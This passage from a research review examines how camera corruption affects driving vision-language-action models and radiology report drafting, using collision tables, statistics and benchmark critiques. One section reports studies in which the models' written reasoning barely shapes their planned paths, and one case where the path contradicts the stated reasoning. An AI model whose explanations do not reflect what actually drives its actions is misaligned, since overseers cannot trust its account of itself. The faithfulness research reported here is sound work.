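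A collision means that a car-sized box moved along the planned path overlaps the box around a road user, placed where nuScenes recorded that road user at that moment. The human drivers' paths produce no collisions. The table gives the results for AutoVLA, which plans five seconds ahead using four recent frames from three front cameras. Compared with the first clean run, "new" counts scenes that collide only in the listed condition, and "resolved" counts scenes that collide only in the clean run.

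| Condition | Collision rate | New / resolved | Change in distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% | – | – |
| Clean, second run | 16.0% | 2 / 3 | +0.01 m |
| Dirt over the road user | 20.9% | 39 / 6 | +0.08 m |
| Dirt elsewhere | 16.9% | 19 / 14 | +0.03 m |
| Moderate glare over the road user | 19.9% | 34 / 8 | +0.05 m |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | 15.7% | 20 / 23 | +0.02 m |
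| Strong glare over the road user | 20.9% | 44 / 11 | +0.14 m |
| Strong glare, latest frame only | 16.6% | 28 / 25 | +0.08 m |
| Fog | 20.2% | 42 / 14 | +0.11 m |
| Rain | 16.6% | 30 / 27 | +0.10 m |

Because each scene is its own comparison, only the scenes whose outcome changes carry information. With dirt over the road user there were 45, of which 39 got worse. McNemar's test gives the probability that 45 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly:

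$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{45}{k}\,2^{-45}\approx 5\times10^{-7}.$$

The true probability is larger because the test treats the scenes as independent, but several scenes from one drive may show the same car. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a split of 39 to 6.

AutoVLA picks its output partly at random, so Guo and Song ran the clean scenes twice. Only five scenes changed outcome between the runs. The randomness was very low, so outcomes may vary more between runs with other planners. Guo and Song also say that damage away from the road user leaves the plan "unchanged". That is true of the overall collision rate, but 33 scenes changed outcome with dirt elsewhere and 43 with glare elsewhere. Damage that doesn't hide the road user still affects which scenes end in a collision, and the changes roughly cancel in the total.

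### How an average can miss the dangerous case

Dirt over a road user raised the collision rate by 30 percent, while rain hardly changed it. Distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of this risk. It was 1.10 metres with clean images, and it increased by only 0.08 metres with the dirt and 0.10 with rain. One reason is that the distance covers only the first three seconds of the path, and most of the collisions come later.

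Averaging over ordinary driving would make the measured effect even smaller. HIDE's scenes are 14 percent of the moments that Guo and Song started from. If dirt over the road user adds 4.8 percentage points to the collision rate in those scenes and dirt has no effect in the others, the average over all moments rises by about 0.7 points. If the dirt covers the road user in only a quarter of those scenes, the rise is about 0.2 points, too small for a benchmark of a few thousand scenes to detect reliably.

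Even within HIDE, most of the danger comes from a few kinds of scene. Dirt over the road user raised the collision rate by 8.4 percentage points when the nearest road user was 10 to 20 metres away, but by only 0.6 points beyond 20 metres. In the pedestrian scenes, the rate rose from 5.3 to 11.2 percent, or about ten more collisions.

*S-RAF* (2024), a framework for testing driving systems in simulation, scores each kind of disturbance by its worst run instead of its average. A planner that fails only when dirt hides a pedestrian would get a bad score, as long as one of the runs included such a case. But the worst result depends heavily on chance and on the number of runs, so this score is better for finding weaknesses than for comparing planners.

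### Planners that speed up and one that slows down

AutoVLA did not become more cautious when it lost sight of a road user. In 36 of the 39 new collisions under dirt, it planned to travel farther than it did with clean images, and the average increase over all 39 was 5.4 metres. The next table compares AutoVLA with two other VLAs. Each cell gives the change in collision rate, in percentage points, and the change in planned distance.

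| Planner | Clean collision rate | Dirt over the road user | Dirt elsewhere | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 16.1% | +4.8 / +0.64 m | +0.7 / −0.03 m | +4.1 / +0.07 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 2.4% | +0.6 / −1.10 m | −0.1 / +0.02 m | +8.7 / +0.23 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0% | 0 / +0.62 m | 0 / +0.42 m | 0 / +0.63 m |

Impromptu-VLA plans only three seconds ahead, and Guo and Song could test it on just 134 scenes, so its collision figures of zero are not evidence of safety. It also planned to travel further when there was dirt anywhere in the image. Dirt covering the road user added 0.17 metres more than dirt elsewhere, a small but statistically significant difference.

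When dirt hid the road user, Qwen-Drive planned to travel about a metre less in five seconds, and its collision rate barely changed. Guo and Song conclude that it slows down when part of the scene is missing, but other results in the paper suggest that slowing down only sometimes prevents extra collisions. In a larger set of 817 daytime scenes, the collision rate was 1.7 points higher with dirt over the road user than with dirt elsewhere. In 1,004 real night scenes with artificial dirt added, the difference was 9.0 points, even though Qwen-Drive still slowed a little. Moderate glare away from the road user, which should have been harmless, raised the collision rate by 2.8 points.

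AutoVLA also did badly at night. When dirt covered the road user in the image, it planned to go 2.75 metres further than when the dirt was elsewhere, and its collision rate was 4.4 percentage points higher. In real rain, neither planner's collision rate changed significantly, but Guo and Song had fewer than 190 rain scenes.

Fog produced the largest increase in collision rate, from 2.4 to 11.1 percent for Qwen-Drive, which had lost less than two PDMS points in fog in the tests by Fu and colleagues. The increase did not recur on 599 held-out scenes from day, night and rain recordings, where Qwen-Drive collided in 5.2 percent of cases both with and without fog. AutoVLA's rate rose by only one percentage point on these scenes, which could be chance. The effect of fog seems to depend strongly on the choice of scenes, so neither PDMS nor the first HIDE result is enough to describe how Qwen-Drive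 performs in fog.

### Collisions that a new plan might prevent

HIDE is still an open-loop test, so its collision rates don't account for replanning. AutoVLA's plans from clean images collide in 16.1 percent of scenes, with first contact typically 4.5 seconds into the plan. Within three seconds, the collision rate is 0.6 percent with clean images, and only strong glare over the road user raises it significantly, to 1.8 percent. A car that replanned every half second would have replaced the colliding plan several times before contact. By then it might have seen the road user past the edge of the dirt, or repeated the same mistake every time.

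Guo and Song attribute the collisions on clean images to a planner that keeps its current speed and hits a car that the human driver stopped behind. Planners are known to rely on data about the car's own motion. Tang, Feng and colleagues trace this to designs that mix the motion data into the planner too early, and *TAD-E2E* (2025) reports that a simple network can do well on nuScenes using that data and no camera images.

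However, keeping the current speed can't explain most of these collisions. Roughly 92 of the 111 collisions with clean images happened in the 247 scenes where the car was almost stationary, at less than half a metre a second. At that speed it would cover under 2.5 metres in five seconds, so AutoVLA must mostly have planned to pull away too early, often into the back of a stationary car. Dirt over the road user added 8.1 points to the collision rate when the car was almost stationary, compared with 2.9 points when it was moving. Many of HIDE's extra collisions would therefore probably be low-speed bumps in a queue, although a pedestrian in front of the car could still be badly hurt.

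### Filling the gap from an earlier image

AutoVLA's collision rate was 16.6 percent when strong glare affected only the latest of its four frames and 20.9 percent when glare affected all four. In the first case, the earlier frames, which go back 1.5 seconds, still show the road user. Brief glare, such as on leaving a tunnel, may therefore be less dangerous for such a planner than a low sun that stays in view for minutes.

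Guo and Song used this finding to design a repair called temporal reference fill (TRF), which needs no retraining. TRF stores the last clear image, compares each new image with it block by block, and flags blocks that have become overexposed or lost most of their texture. If the flagged blocks cover no more than a quarter of the image, TRF fills them in from the stored image. Otherwise, the planner receives the whole stored image.

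With dirt over the road user, TRF lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0 to 16.0 percent, about the same as its rate with clean images. Guo and Song also tested a revised version on the held-out scenes, for which they had fixed their methods and tests in advance. Under dirt, it lowered the collision rate from 25.6 to 21.5 percent for AutoVLA and from 13.4 to 7.3 percent for Qwen-Drive.

The experiments favored TRF because every daytime scene used to develop it had a clear image from two seconds earlier. A car that has driven for an hour with mud on its lens has no such image, and even a two-second-old image won't show a child who has stepped into the road since. Repairing an image can also cause a planner to drive less cautiously. When dirt hid the road user in daylight, TRF restored Qwen-Drive's usual speed, and its collision rate rose from 3.3 to 4.2 percent, although that change could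 be chance.

### How feedback changes a small error

Suppose that, in a closed-loop test, dirt biases the steering, so that the car drifts 0.2 metres to the left every second, and that each second the planner also corrects a share $k$ of the offset $y$ from the middle of the lane:

$$y_{n+1}=(1-k)\,y_n+0.2.$$

If the planner corrects half the offset each second ($k=0.5$), the car settles 0.4 metres off centre and stays in its lane. If the planner doesn't correct the offset ($k=0$), the car is 2 metres off after ten seconds. If the view from the side of the lane is so unfamiliar that the planner steers further away ($k=-0.2$), the car is 5.2 metres off after the same time. An open-loop test would record the same error of 0.2 metres each second in all three cases. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes the harmful version, in which accumulated errors push a car into situations from which the same planner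 struggles to recover.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured such effects by driving a Volkswagen Passat along a public street with a 30 km/h limit while software altered its live sensor data. The alterations were drawn from 41 corruptions for the camera and 31 for LiDAR, the laser sensor. Some camera corruptions that looked mild on recorded footage caused unstable steering, lane departures or collisions on the road, while some that looked severe had little visible effect. The camera system was a small network that outputs only steering, so the result is better evidence about feedback than about language models. A VLA with a longer planning horizon might steer more steadily.

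### Driving scores with noise and delay

Most other closed-loop results come from simulation, often from *Bench2Drive*, by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024). According to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), *Bench2Drive* has 220 routes of about 150 metres each in the CARLA simulator, with traffic the model must respond to. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

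*Bench2Drive-Robust*, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues released in May 2026, is the most direct attempt to combine closed-loop driving with faulty input. According to Guo and Song, it covers camera stream failures, errors in the car's data about its own state, and delayed control commands. These faults can be dangerous even when every image is sharp. For example, a frozen camera may give the planner a clear image of where the car was a second ago.

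*SWIFT* (2026) shows that delay alone can sharply lower a driving score. It delayed each command by a fixed time after the camera images that led to it, while the simulated car kept following the previous command. The driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 milliseconds and 11.3 with a full second, each measured over 660 runs. Other planners may tolerate delay better, but protecting a car by repairing its images or having the model reason for longer could add enough delay to make its driving worse. The revised TRF takes about 127 milliseconds per image on one processor core, and a method that took half a second might harm driving more than the dirt does.

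*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners on ten Bench2Drive routes, with clean images and with the strongest setting of random noise. Of the five, only SimLingo contains a language model.

| Planner | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noisy | Routes with a collision, clean | Routes with a collision, noisy |
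|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 5 | 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 6 | 7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 2 | 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 3 | 7 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 2 | 4 |

Ten routes are too few to say much about any one planner. SimLingo collided on four of ten noisy routes, which is compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74 percent. Its increase from two collisions to four could easily be chance by the test Guo and Song used, even if both original collisions happened again. Only SparseDriveV2's increase could be statistically significant, and only if all of its original collisions happened again. But all five planners got worse, and strong noise probably causes collisions on these routes.

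Fang and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts a small part of each network while the car drives. It raised all five scores on noisy images, but where they tried several configurations for a planner, they report the best-scoring one. TCP-traj scored 56.0 with noise and adjustment, higher than with clean images, which is more likely to be luck than a benefit of noise.

### How much of the score the cameras earn

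*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) includes what amounts to a closed-loop version of the text-only control, a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers towards the next point on the route. The car scored 48.6 on the same ten routes.

By that standard, TCP-traj's small loss under noise does not show that it is robust. With clean images it scored only 6 points more than the blind car, and noise removed about 40 percent of that advantage. SimLingo lost 20 points but still scored 20 points more than the blind car. With noisy images, DriveTransformer and SparseDriveV2 scored lower than the blind car. The comparison is rough because it combines two studies with few routes, but it ranks the planners very differently from the raw score drops.

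The default controller in Bench2Drive can also hide bad steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it sometimes replaces the model's steering with an angle towards the route point, and that in some situations it does so in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. If noise disrupted UniAD's steering, the controller might correct it and the score would look stable. SimLingo and SparseDriveV2 don't use this controller to steer, so the problem probably doesn't affect their results in the noise test.

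Bench2Drive's comfort score has a different flaw, which is that it rewards standing still. The benchmark splits each drive into one-second pieces and counts the share that are smooth enough, and a stationary car passes every time. Mistakes in the code make this worse. For example, the code compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflates the rates by a factor of about 57 and makes normal driving look rough. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. A planner that froze whenever its cameras got dirty could therefore score higher on comfort than one that drove on carefully. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues propose scoring comfort by distance travelled, which reduces the correlation to 0.06.

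### Streets and traffic that people configured

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that CARLA benchmarks use traffic set up by hand, which can differ from real traffic. A high score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports that on held-out routes, a planner called AutoMoT scored 97.6 on one version of Bench2Drive, 87.2 on the next version and 79.5 on *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unusual situations. The 18-point drop from the first score to the last is nearly as large as the drop that noise caused in SimLingo's score, even though AutoMoT's images were not deliberately corrupted.

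Simulated cameras are another weak point. The rendered street and the noise or fog added to it are both approximations, and a planner trained on CARLA's images may react to them differently from one trained on real footage. HIDE has real streets and tracks of real pedestrians, but the plans it tests never move the car. Guo and Song intend to extend it to closed-loop simulation, which would show whether a car that pulls away towards a hidden pedestrian brakes when the pedestrian comes into view.

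## Whether answers to questions predict or cause driving

Asking questions is the easiest way to test a model on damaged images. If models that answer better also drive better, developers can use their scores to predict driving. The scores would be even more useful if a model's written reasoning determined its path, because a false statement in fog would then lead to a wrong manoeuvre. Either of these relationships could hold without the other. For example, large models may both answer and drive better than small ones even if nothing they write affects the steering.

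### Do models that answer better drive better?

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares question answering with driving in 15 open VLMs, 13 of them general-purpose. The models answered 14,000 questions on perception (what is in the image and how far away it is), memory (such as how many vehicles appear across several cameras or moments) and reasoning (what a road user will do next, and in what order some images were taken). Each model then drove a simulated car through 100 scenarios such as merging, roundabouts and pedestrians crossing. The model received a front camera image and a bird's-eye view of the route, and returned a steering value and a target speed. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by factors for safety and efficiency.

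| Questions | Rank correlation with driving score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.664 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| Memory | 0.596 | 0.12 to 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 0.418 | −0.12 to 0.77 |

The paper gives only the correlations. The intervals come from Fisher's approximation for $n=15$ models,

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The intervals are probably too narrow, because at least ten of the 15 models are Qwen, InternVL or versions of them, and models from one family tend to resemble each other. The link between perception questions and driving is probably real, but it could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Reasoning questions may have no link to driving. The intervals also overlap too much to support the paper's conclusion that perception and memory predict driving better than reasoning does.

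Model size may explain part of the link between question scores and driving. Ranking the 15 models by number of parameters gives a correlation of about 0.50 with the driving score, so the question scores may partly reflect that bigger models do most things better. One exception is ReasonDrive, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for driving, which has the lowest average on the memory questions but is the fourth-best driver.

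All 15 models drive very poorly, with scores from 0.02 to 12.6 out of 100 and nine below 1.3. A car that drove half of a route perfectly and then hit another vehicle would score 10, and only one model averaged more than that. Five models scored between 0.70 and 0.91 on a single run each, so their order may be due to chance. The prompt also gives the car's speed and the next points on the route as text, so a model could follow the route without using the image. A correlation among models that drive this poorly might not hold among systems good enough for public roads.

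A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper tests causation more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the kinds of questions where it was furthest behind the best model, without any driving scenarios, and its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0. Training on questions evidently changed the driving, though perhaps not by improving the model's understanding of the road. Memory questions alone raised the overall question score by 0.4 points and the driving score to 5.2, while questions about what road users will do next raised the question score by 7.1 points but the driving score only to 4.6. Training on any of these questions may accustom the model to road scenes and to replying with a bare number or letter, which would also help it output a steering value. Training on the same images with shuffled answers would show how much of the gain depends on the answers being right. The experiment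 also used only one model and single runs.

*Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with four models and 120 simulated scenarios. In half of the scenarios, another vehicle deliberately cut across the car's path. The model chose an action from a list every half second. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning on questions and, for comparison, those for a rule that always drives straight.

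| Model | Correct answers | Route completed | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 54 → 79 | 62 → 67 | 58 → 44 | 37 → 30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 50 → 76 | 53 → 63 | 66 → 56 | 48 → 27 |
| InternVL2-4B | 51 → 72 | 26 → 61 | 85 → 50 | 23 → 32 |
| InternVL2-8B | 59 → 82 | 64 → 66 | 58 → 52 | 33 → 37 |
| Always straight | – | 59 | 58 | 36 |

All four models got further and left the road less often, which agrees with the fine-tuning result in *DriveHierarchy*. Collisions fell for two models and rose for the other two. Leaving the road ended the run, so InternVL2-4B probably collided more because it stayed on the road longer. InternVL2-8B collided in only five more scenarios, which could be chance. But after fine-tuning, it gave the most correct answers of the four models and also collided most often. The driving is still poor. The best fine-tuned model completes 67 percent of the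 route, while a rule that uses no view of the road completes 59 percent.

MetaVQA also doesn't test whether a model can detect road users unaided, which is the part of the task that corruption is most likely to disturb. In both the questions and the driving test, software has already drawn labelled boxes around the relevant road users. In the simulator, the software takes their positions from the simulation, so even a pedestrian hidden by fog would have a box.

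Training on questions seems to do much less for a model that has already learned to drive. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a planner trained with and without language tasks, using 3.1 million moments of expert driving in the CARLA simulator. The version without language tasks scored 84.7 on Bench2Drive, and the version that also learned to answer questions and comment on its driving scored 84.4. Each score is an average over three training runs that varied by about 1.5 points. The questions in *DriveHierarchy* may have given an untrained model its first exposure to road scenes, which SimLingo's planner got from expert demonstrations. If so, the jump from 0.9 to 8.0 is a poor guide to what better answers would do for a finished driving system.

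Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose VLMs in *CausalDriveBench*, mostly as finished systems. They asked the models questions about cause and effect, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red, and measured how far each model's planned path was from the human driver's. Accuracy on the questions and path error were almost uncorrelated ($r=-0.1$). With only 13 models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

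In one pair of models in that study, the model that answered more questions correctly was the worse planner. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose VLM, answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly and had a path error of 1.79 metres. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA with the same language backbone, had a lower path error of 1.31 metres but answered only 36.9 percent correctly. That is less than the 45.8 percent expected from guessing, partly because answers that the scoring program could not read counted as wrong.

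Path error is a weak predictor of simulated driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, which could easily be chance. NAVSIM's PDM score correlated much more strongly with the driving score, at 0.90 across eight planners, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Of its components, progress along the road predicted the driving score best (0.83) and collision avoidance worst (0.45). All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which left too little variation for it to predict much.

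SafeDrive had the best collision component of any planner but came only fifth in simulated driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the version of the driving score they use keeps those penalties separate. Their study supports using the PDM score as a rough substitute for simulated driving, but not question scores, which it does not include.

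### Does the written reasoning produce the path?

A model may write that a pedestrian is crossing and then slow down for some other reason. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), reasoning is faithful if it leads the model to its action, and verifying this requires controlled changes to the written reasoning. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests deleting a critical object from the reasoning and checking whether the path changes as it should.

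In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples from recorded drives. Each example pairs camera images and a text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route with a written explanation and the human driver's path. For their first experiment, they trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with parts of this information missing and tested them in a closed-loop simulation where other road users follow their recorded movements. The table gives results for a three-second plan.

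| What the version had | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and reasoning | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and text | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Text only | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning, no text | 79.2 | 6.58% |

The version without visual input drove as well as the version that had visual input and generated reasoning. A second model, LLaVA-1.6, showed the same pattern. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the model plans largely without using it. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

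Comparing separately trained versions shows which inputs a model can do without, but not whether a version trained with images uses them. The test may also be too easy. Speed and route largely determine where a car will be in three seconds, and a test on which a model without images scores 92.5 probably has few scenes in which someone steps into the road. The version without text still scored 79.2, compared with 37.0 for the same model before any fine-tuning, so images can support a good deal of planning when the model has no easier input to rely on. The explanations may have contributed too, because GPT-4.1 wrote them with the human driver's future path as part of its input, and the models may have learned to justify a path instead of working one out.

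The revised paper also tests the fully trained version more directly, by changing its inputs. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene left its score at 92.3, and replacing the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one left it at 92.2. This is much better evidence that the finished model hardly used either, although individual paths could have changed without changing the average. Strangely, cropping the images and adding noise lowered the score to 90.8, more than swapping the whole scene did. If the images had no influence, neither change should have mattered.

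Song and colleagues also measured the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When the model generated its path, 1.8 percent of the final layer's attention went to the images, 27.0 percent to the text about speed, history and route, and 19.4 percent to the reasoning. These figures are weak evidence that the path is disconnected from the images or the reasoning, because the reasoning received nearly a fifth of the attention and image information can reach the path through other tokens that have already incorporated it.

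Their last test, which needs no training, falsifies the text. When the text described the car as also drifting sideways at a tenth of its speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the drift would have carried the car. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, overreacted less, by a factor of 1.35. Some change is reasonable, because a planner should respond to its own speed. The result of a second version of the test is harder to justify. When Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, the path turned the other way while the reasoning still argued for the original direction. They found this contradiction in every output they inspected. The test shows that the text affects the path, but a model that depends on the text could still use its cameras as well.

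Models that other groups built for driving do use their cameras. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took four finished vision-language-action models, kept the images fixed and edited each model's reasoning before it planned a path. Because any rewording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the average change in the path in metres.

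| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Missing text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than text with the wrong meaning did. Reversing ORION's decision changed its path no more than paraphrasing the decision did. Meaning mattered more in both Alpamayo models, but even in Alpamayo 1.5, the strongest edit moved the path only 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did.

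Across 349 recorded events, Manalu and colleagues found that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changed its path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, whereas a wrong decision moved the path by 0.64 metres. A correct explanation may add little because the model derives it from the same images as the path, while a wrong one may still pull the path off course. That would matter in fog, where more explanations are wrong. Chembu and colleagues saw no change in the path when they replaced the model's reasoning, but they tested only one scene.

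Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths went in the stated direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The check is crude because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. Alpamayo's statements may often describe such small nudges, while AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which looks more like turning.

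Better planning scores would not show whether the content of a model's explanations affects its plan. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of Alpamayo R1 report improved planning, but object that such scores don't show whether the plan depends on an understanding of the scene. Even if planning error falls when a model writes explanations, the improvement could come from the extra computation that writing them allows. Testing whether the content matters requires changing it while keeping everything else fixed.

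Language instructions can change the path a model plans if training makes them informative. To train SimLingo, Renz and colleagues computed several possible futures for the same simulated moment and wrote an instruction for each, such as changing lane or driving towards a traffic cone. Since the image was the same each time, SimLingo had to use the instruction to find the right path. It followed 73 percent of new instructions, compared with 25 or 28 percent (the paper gives both figures) for a version that had learned only the simulator's standard commands. The effect on ordinary driving was small, with the Bench2Drive score rising from 84.4 to 85.1, which is within the variation between training runs. Unlike an instruction, a commentary that SimLingo writes itself adds no information that the image lacks. Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in driving when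 SimLingo wrote one before planning.

In *Lost in Fog*, the explanation and the path both came from the same corrupted image. Paths with a changed explanation probably deviated by about two metres more at a typical waypoint than the others. In the same model, Alpamayo R1, rewriting the decision without changing the image moved the path by only about half a metre. The corrupted image therefore probably caused most of the deviation directly, rather than by changing the explanation.

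### Losing answers and losing driving skill under the same corruption

These correlations describe how models differ on ordinary images, not how corruption affects them. *DriveHierarchy* takes its questions from seven sources, including DriveBench, which contains corrupted images, but it gives no separate results for such images. Interpreting a corruption benchmark requires knowing whether the models that lose the most correct answers in fog also lose the most driving skill.

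A correlation on clean images can't replace a test on corrupted ones, because planners with nearly equal clean scores can differ widely in fog, as AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive did. Driving can also get worse more suddenly than an average score over thousands of questions. In one scene that Fu and colleagues chose as an illustration, a planner scored 94 with a clean image and 86 at a blur radius of 5 pixels, then left the drivable area at a radius of 6.

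A brief search found no study that measures how much the same corruption worsens both answers and driving across several models. Mammen and colleagues scored answers, while Fu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues scored driving paths. The other corruption test for driving models listed in *Hidden Hazards* scores simulated driving. Song and colleagues tested one model's driving on cropped and noisy images but did not report how well it answered questions about them.

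Such a study would need more models than most of these papers tested. It would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from zero, or 14 if the true correlation were 0.7. Researchers would also have to decide whether to measure the loss in accuracy or in the reliability of the model's confidence, since corruption can affect one much more than the other.

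Researchers could test for cause in a single model by giving it foggy images together with the explanation it had written for the clean ones. If its driving path recovered, the fog would be harming the path at least partly by changing the explanation, and errors in what the model writes about a foggy scene would be a direct concern for driving. If the path stayed bad, the fog would be affecting the steering in some other way, which a test of the model's answers might miss.

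## Clinical reports, readers and prospective use with poor images

When a hospital uses a VLM to read scans, the VLM usually drafts a report for a radiologist. A blurred scan then harms a patient only if someone uses it, the draft gets something important wrong and the radiologist doesn't notice. Medical question benchmarks measure part of the middle step. Clinical studies have examined the other steps, mostly for chest X-rays, but hardly any compare good images with poor ones.

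### Draft reports in hospital use

The largest study comes from Northwestern Medicine, a network of 12 hospitals in and around Chicago. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe a model that drafts a report within seconds of any X-ray. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists reported 11,980 X-rays with its help, which the researchers compared with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using it. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started as AI drafts, rated 800 reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The hospitals later issued corrections to 16 of the unassisted reports and 17 of the assisted ones.

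The article has no image-quality criterion or analysis by image quality. The sample probably included poor X-rays, but the results can't show how well the drafts worked on them. If 5 percent of the X-rays were poor, they would account for about 600 assisted reports, of which fewer than one would normally need a correction. If the drafts made corrections five times as likely on those 600, total corrections would rise from 16 to about 19, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. The raters would have seen only about 20 reports on poor X-rays. Radiologists also loaded the draft by selecting a template, so they may have skipped it when an X-ray looked bad.

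Huang and colleagues also had software search the drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs, without alerting anyone. The software flagged 24 of the 33 cases in which a radiologist later contacted the clinical team. Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain, the kind of finding a poor image would probably hide first.

A newer trial excluded poor images. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts from a small VLM. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients, and a senior radiologist then revised the reports. With the drafts, reporting took 121 seconds instead of 148, and five expert raters gave the reports an average of 4.36 out of 5 instead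 of 4.12. The trial excluded X-rays with severe movement, wrong exposure or missing anatomy, and technologists checked every X-ray that went in. It also excluded patients who had earlier chest X-rays to compare, so the result applies to patients with good images and no earlier X-rays for comparison.

In the trial, radiologists with the drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4 percent of patients, compared with 36.1 percent for those without, a difference of about 48 patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to report "possible" findings as definite. The trial had no independent reference such as a CT scan, so we don't know whether the extra diagnoses were correct. If drafts have the same effect when an X-ray is hazy, they will make reports sound more certain even though the evidence is weaker.

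*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) is also mainly about speed. It studied AI triage and AI-assisted reports in routine use in Singapore. In ultrasound, the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes several studies of language models and radiology reports, none of which involved sonographers or prospective clinical use.

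### Reports drafted from poor X-rays

The most relevant test of report quality uses real X-rays rather than artificially corrupted ones. *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to grade the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a US hospital, and then compared drafts from 1,780 standard X-rays, 515 mildly poor ones and 514 severely poor ones. The models received one frontal view and no earlier X-rays. Clinical F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of real findings that a draft mentions with the share of mentioned findings that are real. Word overlap measures how closely the draft's wording matches the radiologist's.

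| Model | Clinical F1: standard / mild / severe | Word overlap: standard / mild / severe |
|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT | 0.275 / 0.291 / 0.275 | 0.390 / 0.338 / 0.367 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.185 / 0.197 / 0.177 | 0.137 / 0.128 / 0.130 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 0.252 / 0.269 / 0.274 | 0.243 / 0.222 / 0.246 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.243 / 0.239 / 0.275 | 0.236 / 0.219 / 0.236 |

The clinical scores hardly fall, and for both Qwen models they are highest on the worst X-rays, even though the abstract describes "severe performance degradation". But this is not good evidence of robustness, because R2GenGPT's drafts mention only about a quarter of the findings even on standard X-rays, which leaves its score little room to fall.

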